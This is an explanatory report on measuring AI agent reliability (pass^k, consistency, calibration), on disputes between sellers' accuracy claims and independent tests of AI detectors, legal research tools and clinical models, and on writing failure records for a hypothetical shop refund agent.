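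The shop can do much more about the steady agent's errors than about the erratic agent's. Staff can read the steady agent's failed requests, work out what they have in common, and ask the seller for a fix. If there isn't one, the shop can send all requests of that kind to staff. This won't work for the erratic agent, because its next error may come on a request that it handled correctly yesterday. It may also give opposite answers to two customers with the same broken kettle, which is hard to justify to the one who was refused. The shop could have the agent decide every request twice and send disagreements to staff. This would catch many of the erratic agent's errors, at about twice the running cost, but none of the steady agent's.

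Most real agents are probably somewhere in between, and the shop has to repeat its requests to find out where. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers objected that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, when repeated runs are the only way to measure consistency. Running each request five times would show whether the same requests keep failing. But five passes wouldn't prove that the agent handles a particular request reliably, since even the erratic agent would pass 70 percent of the requests all five times.

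### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers use two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at the same test case succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With one run they are equal, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has about a 42 percent chance of succeeding in all of three runs and over a 98 percent chance of succeeding in at least one.

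Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work where someone can discard the failures. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a program, run automatic tests on all of them and keep one that passes. A customer who asks for a refund gets one decision, so *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for jobs like customer service. But a dishonest customer may try again after a refusal, and needs only one wrong approval. If a correct refusal counts as a success, the chance that such a customer gets a refund within k attempts is 1 − pass^k.

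To estimate the two measures, testers run each case n times and count the c successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If five of six runs succeed, there are 15 ways to pick four runs, and 5 of those leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is one third. Raising the observed success rate, 5/6, to the fourth power gives 48 percent instead. On average, this shortcut makes pass^k too high. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that the corresponding shortcut makes pass@k too low.

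Testers should also calculate pass^k for each case before averaging. Raising the overall score to the power k assumes that every case is equally likely to fail. An agent that averages 93 percent can have a pass^5 anywhere from about 70 percent, if its failures are spread evenly across cases, to 93 percent, if some cases always fail and the rest always pass.

Even a correct pass^k can miss changes on individual tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k is an average, and compares repeated runs of each task to see which tasks have become more or less consistent. For example, a new version of the refund agent could become dependable on ten requests and erratic on ten others while its pass^k stays the same.

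### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat consistency as only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, takes four dimensions of reliability from those fields and defines twelve measures for AI agents.

**Consistency** is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. The main measure uses p̂, the share of runs at a task that succeed:

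outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score. The researchers designed it this way so that the measure wouldn't simply repeat the accuracy score. They also measured whether the agent took the same steps each time and used similar amounts of time and money.

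**Robustness** is whether performance survives changes that shouldn't matter. Testers measure it by perturbation testing, in which they alter the conditions but keep the task the same:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on the originals, up to a maximum of 1

The researchers had a language model reword each task five times the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. In separate tests they changed date formats and field names, and made tool calls fail at random. The shop could do the same with its old requests, as long as somebody checks that each rewording still calls for the same decision. It should also simulate a payment system that stops responding just after the money has moved, because an agent that tries again may pay twice. The ratio has a weakness here too, because the agent still scores 1 if rewording fixes five requests and breaks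 five others.

**Predictability** is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and compared the answer with the outcome:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90 percent confident loses 0.01 on a task if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

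**Safety**, which the study defines narrowly, depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A language model read the transcripts to find violations and rate them. In one of the study's examples, an airline's agent changes a booking without checking the caller's identity, because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the right person and no harm results, but somebody who guessed a reference could change another person's booking the same way. If the refund agent skipped an identity check like this, a tester who checked only the ledger would record a success.

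The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because violations are rare, and averaging would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes one in the other 1 percent. They treat safety as a separate, hard constraint, but their safety score is also an average, so that agent would score 0.99. The shop would learn more from a list of the violations.

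### What the Princeton study found

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on jobs such as finding facts on the web and reading spreadsheets. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 in which earlier reviewers had found errors. They ran every task five times and turned off random word choice in the models where possible. Outcomes still varied, which the researchers attributed to causes such as rounding and server load.

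The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, came out on March 13, 2024, and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on May 19, 2026. The results therefore don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but several models did worse when the task was reworded, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Recent models broke fewer rules. In the customer service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a serious concern for the refund agent's buyer.

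The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the researchers built their scales. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than the 0.71 of an agent that gets 71 percent of tasks right. A weak agent can score well on consistency by failing the same tasks each time, which leaves less room for the score to rise as models improve.

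In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their choice of measures is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. They doubt that reliability will keep improving in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in three years, because they expect going from 90 to 99 percent to be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9.

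The earlier version also contained mistakes. Four readers noticed that its consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes. The researchers also found that agents could access the GAIA answers, in one case through a file in a folder they could open. The final version corrects both problems and shows the same general trend.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

In November, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that require the same reasoning. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct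 answers. The table shows the top five models and two others.

| Model | One try | Same prompt, four out of four | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
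| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when every run and variant had to be right. Much of that drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers, and a model that fails one prompt every time fails the whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra loses only 0.3 points when it has to answer the same prompt correctly four times. It resembles the steady agent, since nearly all its errors are on prompts it always gets wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic and loses 16 points. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the strictest score came from prompts that a model never got right, and half from prompts it got right only some of the time. The best new models may therefore be steadier than those in the Princeton study, though the prompts here were single questions without tools, and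 long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong.

These scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it, and a variant only if at least one of seven had. Everyday questions of similar simplicity are probably easier for the models. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. People working without tools got 91 percent of the original prompts right, a lower score than the best models got on a single try, but the researchers didn't ask them to answer the variants or repeat their answers.

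A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail its variants, and in most of the families where a leading model had trouble, it had trouble with just one prompt. The shop therefore shouldn't assume that a request the agent handles well will still work when another customer words it differently. Visual mistakes made up 73 percent of wrong answers, so an agent that judges photographs of damaged goods needs extra testing. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strictest measure rose from 35 percent at its low setting to 68 percent at its highest. The shop should test at the setting its customers will get, particularly since sellers can change it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

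### Whether the agent knows when it will fail

If the agent could flag the cases where its confidence was low, the shop could send them to staff. This might catch some of the errors that the shop can't prevent by keeping certain types of case from the agent. A product's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the product is correct. For example, 80 percent of the decisions made with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Testers group decisions by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct decisions. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

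Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88 percent confident on average and right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest questions in a test about how long people live, their confidence was 34 percent, but their chance of being right was about 10 percent. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved since, but most of the agents they tested were still badly overconfident on τ-bench.

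Tools can make this worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search, which return unreliable material, systematically made agents overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. The agents' confidence scores were still useful for ranking cases, but not as probabilities.

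To decide which cases to send to staff, the shop needs an agent whose confidence is lower for the decisions it is more likely to get wrong. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence in every decision and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't tell which decisions to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out their failures. Training may help agents predict only some of their failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small model that learned, from the results of text-based games, to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not clearly learn which attempts at a task would fail. If that holds for other agents, stated confidence will help most with the steady agent's errors, which the shop could have prevented anyway by not giving it the tasks it fails.

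The shop can check this with little extra work by asking the agent for its confidence during the repeated runs. If the least confident tenth of decisions contains far more than a tenth of the errors, it is worth having staff review those decisions. The shop should correct its answer key before running this check. When the Princeton researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for nearly every agent, because an agent looks overconfident when its confident, correct answers are marked wrong.

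### Working with a reviewer or alone

How consistent an agent has to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works on its own. If staff review every refund before it is issued, a bad proposal wastes a minute of their time. For some work, variety is an advantage, such as when a shop wants ten different ideas for a product description.

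Review only makes up for inconsistency if the reviewers catch the errors. They can concentrate on the types of request the steady agent gets wrong, but they have to read every proposal from the erratic agent with equal care, which uses up much of the time it was supposed to save. Reviewers who have approved two hundred good proposals in a row may also not read the next one closely.

Rabanser and colleagues think agents that act alone where the stakes are high need accuracy between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before unpredictable failures stop mattering. This range is their judgement and isn't derived from the harm errors would cause. It seems too strict for most of the refund agent's work, because the shop can reverse a wrongful refusal when the customer complains, and a wrongful payment for a pair of shoes is a small loss. For payments to strangers, even 99.9 percent could be too lax, and the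 shop should rely on a control in the payment system.

The shop could therefore let the agent act alone on the types of request where repeated and reworded runs show few errors, and keep staff approval for the others. Disputed deliveries would still need approval for now, whether or not the agent fails on the same ones each time, because it got a quarter of them wrong. The shop would also need to check whether the 5 percent error rate on routine requests comes from the same requests each time. If so, it can require approval for those too. Otherwise, it has to decide whether to accept occasional errors that could occur on any routine request.

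## Comparing sellers' claims with independent results

The shop's own test neither proved nor disproved the refund agent's advertised 95 percent. Many buyers can't run such a test, so they depend on academics, testing companies and consumer protection agencies to check sellers' claims. In the best-documented disputes, the seller's number and the outsider's often measured different things, so a much lower independent result doesn't by itself show that the seller lied. A buyer has to find out which number bears on the claim.

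### Workado's AI-text detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98 percent accuracy, or sometimes 98.3, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Its customers were mainly advertisers, marketers, students and other writers. Unlimited use cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024.

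The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, gave a different account in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. Students in Norway had built the model behind the tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online as RoBERTa-academic-detector, and Workado used it without adjusting it. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3 percent figure from the students' results on academic text and never tested the tool on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

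The students had also tested the model on other writing and published the results. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the model recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. Workado could therefore have found this evidence against its advertisement alongside the results that supported it.

The FTC publicized the lower figure. Its press release gave the tool's accuracy on general text as 53 percent, and an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". That is harsher than the students' results, because a coin toss would also flag about half of the human texts. Overall accuracy, which was 74.5 percent, is an average of the success rates on AI and human texts. If both of the students' figures come from the same test, the model was therefore right about more than 74.5 percent of the human texts. The advertisement was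 still badly wrong, and a tool that misses nearly half of all AI writing is a poor buy for a marketer who wants to know whether a text will pass as human.

Workado settled with the FTC, whose commissioners voted 3–0 for the final order. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the order to August 28, 2025. According to the FTC, Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of any AI-detection product unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* reports that the company could not be reached for comment.

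The order settles allegations that no court has ruled on. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof. But a final order legally binds the company's future conduct, and each violation can cost it up to $53,088.

### The evidence a seller needs before it advertises

The FTC alleged that Workado's 98 percent claim was false or misleading, or that the company had not substantiated it at the time. Either would violate section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. On the second ground, the FTC doesn't have to establish the product's true accuracy. A seller who makes up a number can't defend it on that ground with a later test, because the seller needed the evidence when it advertised.

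The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the required evidence as "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", but does not specify how many test cases are enough or how recent they must be. Under the proposed order, Workado also had to describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. These terms bind only Workado, but other sellers can use them as a guide to what the FTC expects.

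Suppose the refund agent's seller based its 95 percent claim on the laboratory's benchmark score for the underlying model. It would be in much the same position as Workado, relying on somebody else's result on a different task. The seller would have a far better defence if it had tested the agent on several hundred real refund requests before advertising, even though the shop later measured 93 percent. The age of that test would presumably become a problem if the seller had since replaced the model.

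### Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and judges have punished lawyers who cited these cases. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, began selling AI research tools in late 2023. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said the method behind its Westlaw tool cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

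The tools used retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so that the model can read the law instead of recalling it. The companies offered no test results to support their claims. Reynolds points out that they advertised the tools as hallucination-free because of how they had built them.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this inference with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so that nobody could accuse them of selecting ones the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand and graded the answers themselves.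 Another grader, who had not seen their grades, scored 48 answers and agreed with them on 85 percent.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the point or gave no sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
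| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, and the results would have supported a claim that the tools hallucinated less than a general chatbot.

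The last column makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it should, because the tool gave so few complete answers that it had little opportunity to be wrong. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth of its complete answers, and both Thomson Reuters tools did so in more than two fifths of theirs. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

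The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, and it named a real case that another judge had decided. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis explained that its promise covered linked citations, which users can check. The Wilgarten citation was real, so LexisNexis could call it free of hallucination in this narrow sense. But a lawyer also needs the case to support the argument. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by LexisNexis's standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still be called free of hallucination.

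### The sellers' objections

Thomson Reuters first objected that the original version of the study had tested the wrong product, Ask Practical Law AI, instead of the Westlaw tool, which the company recommended. Thomson Reuters had designed Ask Practical Law AI to search the company's own practice guides and decline questions they did not cover, so it did badly on questions about cases and statutes. This is a good explanation for why 62 percent of its answers were incomplete. However, the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company gave them access around the time the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated on a third of the questions.

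Thomson Reuters then said its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy, "based on how our customers use it". The company had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suspected that the researchers had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

That may well be true. Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose, and they say that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday work. Their 42 percent therefore doesn't refute the company's 90 percent. They aimed to show that hallucinations had not gone away, which doesn't require a representative sample.

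The company's own figure of 90 percent accuracy means that one answer in ten is inaccurate, which also fits poorly with its earlier advertising of "nearly zero" hallucinations. The two claims are compatible only if "hallucination" means something narrower than inaccuracy, such as an invented case, and one Thomson Reuters executive does seem to have used the word that way. Outsiders can't check the 90 percent figure because only the company knows what its customers ask.

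LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than the researchers found. It had also released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after they finished testing the old one. LexisNexis still promoted the study's finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters said was unsuited to the test.

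### Later tests of legal research tools

The 2024 results are for products that are now old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat those results with caution. Later tests have given both better and worse results, partly because they covered different products and tasks.

The most favourable independent test is *VLAIR* (2025), in which the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal research products and ChatGPT. When the products gave an answer, they were 78 to 81 percent accurate. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, they got 74 to 78 percent, while lawyers working without generative AI got 69 percent. The lawyers may have lost points because their shorter answers sometimes left out things the marking scheme required.

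Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results of Vals AI's legal research evaluation. Vals AI lets sellers withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major seller took part and then kept its results private. If sellers with low scores are the most likely to withdraw, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

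Westlaw and Lexis both advertise tools that compare the laws of all fifty states, and Westlaw promises "comprehensive reports". In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested these tools with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool answered 58 percent correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64 percent correctly. Answering yes every time would have scored 50 percent.

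Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the laws in the answer key, but only half of its yes answers were correct. Lexis+ AI found 29 percent of the laws. It was more accurate when asked about a few states than when it ran the full fifty-state survey that LexisNexis advertised. On a set of 24 questions, asking about three states at a time changed half of its answers and raised its accuracy from 66 to 83 percent.

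Some of the researchers had also helped to develop a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83 percent. When they checked STARA's apparent mistakes, they found that many were errors in the answer key, which attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled. Of the 181 laws that STARA seemed to have reported wrongly, 135 were real laws that the attorneys had missed. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent.

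Afane and colleagues did not recheck all of the commercial tools' answers as they did STARA's, so 58 and 64 percent are best compared with STARA's original 83 percent. Rechecking them all would probably have helped Westlaw only a little. In a check of three questions across the states, only 5 of its 47 apparent false reports were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut background that they gave the other tools, which made the comparison slightly unfair to Westlaw.

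Lawyers are still submitting AI errors to courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In a federal case that came up in October 2026, someone had copied points of law from Westlaw's AI into court filings and admitted they hadn't checked them first. But the tracker can't be used to work out how often any product fails, because nobody knows how many questions lawyers asked. Afane and colleagues note that the incidents reported by the time of their study came mostly from general chatbots, not legal research products.

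### Epic's sepsis model

An older dispute over a conventional prediction model shows how the choice of outcome can affect a score. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

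In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays.

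Part of the explanation is that Epic had counted sepsis as starting when clinicians intervened. A model can do well on that measure by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but that warning is of little use to the doctor. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria to date the onset and counted only the warnings that came before it. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers should do before using it.

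Epic revised the model in 2022 to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the version hospitals can buy now.

### Allegations without a published test

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement and said an investigation had found that Pieces made deceptive claims about its accuracy. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) quotes more cautious wording from the agreement, in which Texas called the rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the claims "may have violated" the state's consumer protection law.

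Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no money. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also said the press release misrepresented the agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) says that the company must now clearly and conspicuously disclose the basis for such metrics.

Neither side published a test from which a hospital could work out the true rate. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a test. But a company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that a second AI system checked a selection of summaries and passed suspected hallucinations to a physician. If the physician saw only those, the count would leave out every hallucination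 that the second system missed, and the rate would be too low. Nobody could estimate how much too low without having people read some of the summaries that the second system had cleared.

The largest consumer protection cases of 2026 are at an earlier stage. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The FTC confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas demand information and do not mean that the FTC has found a violation. The suits are harder to settle with a test than the Workado case because "safe" is not a numerical claim, so the parties may first have to argue about what it meant.

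### Why the numbers differ

Four causes account for most of the gaps between sellers' claims and independent results. The buyer of the refund agent can ask about each before signing a contract.

| Cause | Example | What the shop can ask the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong population | Workado used a result for academic abstracts to sell a tool for marketing copy | Whose refund requests did you test? |
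| Wrong outcome | LexisNexis promised that linked citations were real, but lawyers need them to support the argument | Did you check the payments or only the agent's messages? |
| Untested inference from design | Sellers of legal tools assumed that retrieval had removed hallucinations | Which test shows that the agent follows the policy, and not just that it can read it? |
| Changed product | LexisNexis replaced its tool just after the researchers had tested it | Which configuration did you test, and what has changed since? |

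A claim can have more than one of these problems. Outsiders can make the same mistakes as sellers. Thomson Reuters, for example, argued that the researchers' questions were unlike its customers'. Pieces doesn't fit into the table because, without a published measurement, nobody can say whether there was a gap or how large it was.

These cases do not show how common overclaiming is. They are well known because something went wrong, and the FTC has no reason to issue an order about an accurate advertisement. Magesh and colleagues chose products whose sellers had made unusually strong promises. The Vals AI results are the most favorable to sellers of those discussed here, but they do not confirm any seller's claim, because Vals AI compared products with lawyers and did not check advertised figures.

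To estimate how often sellers exaggerate, researchers would have to test a random sample of advertised claims. They would also need the sellers' cooperation or a lot of time, because some sellers restrict access. LexisNexis's terms of service, for example, prohibit automated queries.

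## Documenting limitations, failure scenarios and risky uses

The Norwegian students' published results showed that Workado's detector missed nearly half of AI-written general text. But hardly anyone looks up undergraduate research before paying $49 for a subscription, so the warning could help customers only if Workado put it on the product page.

The shop now has to write similar warnings about the refund agent for its own staff. The testers know that the agent does badly on disputed deliveries and that nobody has tried it in Spanish, but whoever runs the chat desk in March won't know this unless the testers write it down.

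### What a usable record contains

The table shows a short record for the refund agent. The details are invented, like the test results.

| Part of the record | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Configuration and date | Configuration of December 15, 2026; record written on December 30 |
| Intended users and uses | Customers who write in English through the chat window about orders placed directly with the shop |
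| Excluded uses | Marketplace orders |
| Foreseeable misuse | A stranger types in someone else's order number and asks for the money on a new card; a manager turns the agent on for marketplace orders in a busy week |
| Test conditions | 400 requests drawn at random from January to March 2026, one run each, scored from the payment ledger |
| Results by subgroup | Routine cases: 342 of 360 correct (95%); disputed deliveries: 30 of 40 (75%) |
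| Known limitations | Often wrong about disputed deliveries |
| Failure scenarios | A separate entry for each |
| Untested areas | Requests in Spanish; whether customers who write poor English get worse decisions; whether the agent decides the same request the same way twice |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027, or any earlier change to the configuration |

Excluded uses are easy to confuse with untested areas. The seller has said that the agent can't handle marketplace orders, so the shop should keep those away from it. Nobody knows how well it handles Spanish, and it may do fine. If the record lumped the two together, the shop might never test the agent in Spanish.

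Foreseeable misuse covers what people will do despite the instructions. The manager in the table has read that marketplace orders are excluded, but might let the agent handle them anyway because there are 300 messages in the queue and the agent seems to be working. If the shop anticipates this, it can make the setting harder to change.

A known limitation is a condition under which the product is known to perform worse or not work. A note that the product is "often wrong about disputed deliveries" is enough to make the shop cautious, but it doesn't help the seller fix the fault or the staff notice it. For that, the shop needs a failure scenario, which describes how the failure arises, what it leads to, how often it happens (if known) and what to do about it.

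### An entry for disputed deliveries

Suppose the shop has read the transcripts of the agent's ten errors on disputed deliveries and checked that its test database included the carrier's photographs. The fault is therefore in the product and not in the test. The shop's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applies to | Refund agent, configuration of December 15, 2026 |
| Trigger | The carrier has marked a parcel as delivered, and the customer says it did not arrive |
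| Path | The agent looks up the order, takes the carrier's status as proof of delivery and refuses the refund. It does not open the delivery photograph, which the return policy tells it to check |
| Consequence | A customer entitled to a refund does not get one and may dispute the charge with the card company |
| Frequency | 30 of 40 sampled disputes decided correctly (75%; 95 percent interval about 60% to 86%) |
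| Detection | The ledger does not reveal it, because a wrongful refusal and a correct one both leave no payment. Every Monday, staff read the past week's refusals in which the customer mentioned a missing parcel |
| Restriction | From January 4, the chat window asks whether the parcel arrived and sends everyone who answers "no" to staff |
| Remedy | The seller is to make the agent check the photograph; the shop will then test it on new disputes |
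| Owner | The head of customer service, who alone can lift the restriction |

The interval is wide, but the shop can still act on it because the shop wouldn't let the agent decide these cases alone at either end.

The restriction will miss some disputed deliveries, because some customers will click the wrong button and others will mention the missing parcel only after ten minutes of complaining about something else. The Monday check therefore has to continue. Because the shop counts a needless handover as an error, it also has to amend the return policy to reserve disputed deliveries for staff. The seller's claim then covers an easier set of requests, and the shop needs new requests to test it.

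If the seller had written only that the agent "may make mistakes", staff would have no reason to treat a missing parcel differently from a pair of shoes that doesn't fit. That warning is true of every agent, and it would stay true if this one made twice as many mistakes, so nobody could show it to be wrong. The shop's entry is specific enough that it could be wrong, for instance if the agent also fails when the photograph is blurred, and then somebody would correct it. A general warning may still be worth showing to customers, who won't read the record and should check what the agent tells them.

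### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the best-known early form of such a record, the model card, in 2019. It is a short document, accompanying a trained model, in which the developer describes the model's intended uses and the uses it wasn't made for. The developer also reports test results separately for groups of people, such as by age, gender or skin type, and for combinations of these. The shop follows the same reasoning when it divides its results into routine cases and disputed deliveries, but it groups them by type of request instead of type of person.

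A model card does not cover what a company adds to the model. Developers such as Meta and OpenAI later began publishing system cards, which also cover safeguards and how the parts work together. The leading AI laboratories' system cards now describe many safety tests and can run to hundreds of pages. But they usually cover only the laboratory's own model and safeguards, so they will not include the shop's disputed deliveries.

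### A record for each claim

Palia and colleagues start from a decision that someone has to make, such as whether the refund agent may work without staff approval. Their Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record links that decision to one claim and one dated configuration, so another claim would need a separate record.

The work has six steps. The shop first writes down the decision, the alternatives and the claim it would need to justify that decision. It then describes the risk, including who could get hurt and how. Next it produces evidence for a stated purpose, such as finding failures or estimating how common they are, and then interprets that evidence. Someone independent, or at least from another department, challenges the interpretation, and the shop records any remaining disagreement. Finally, the shop records its decision, who made it and what would cause the shop to reconsider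 it.

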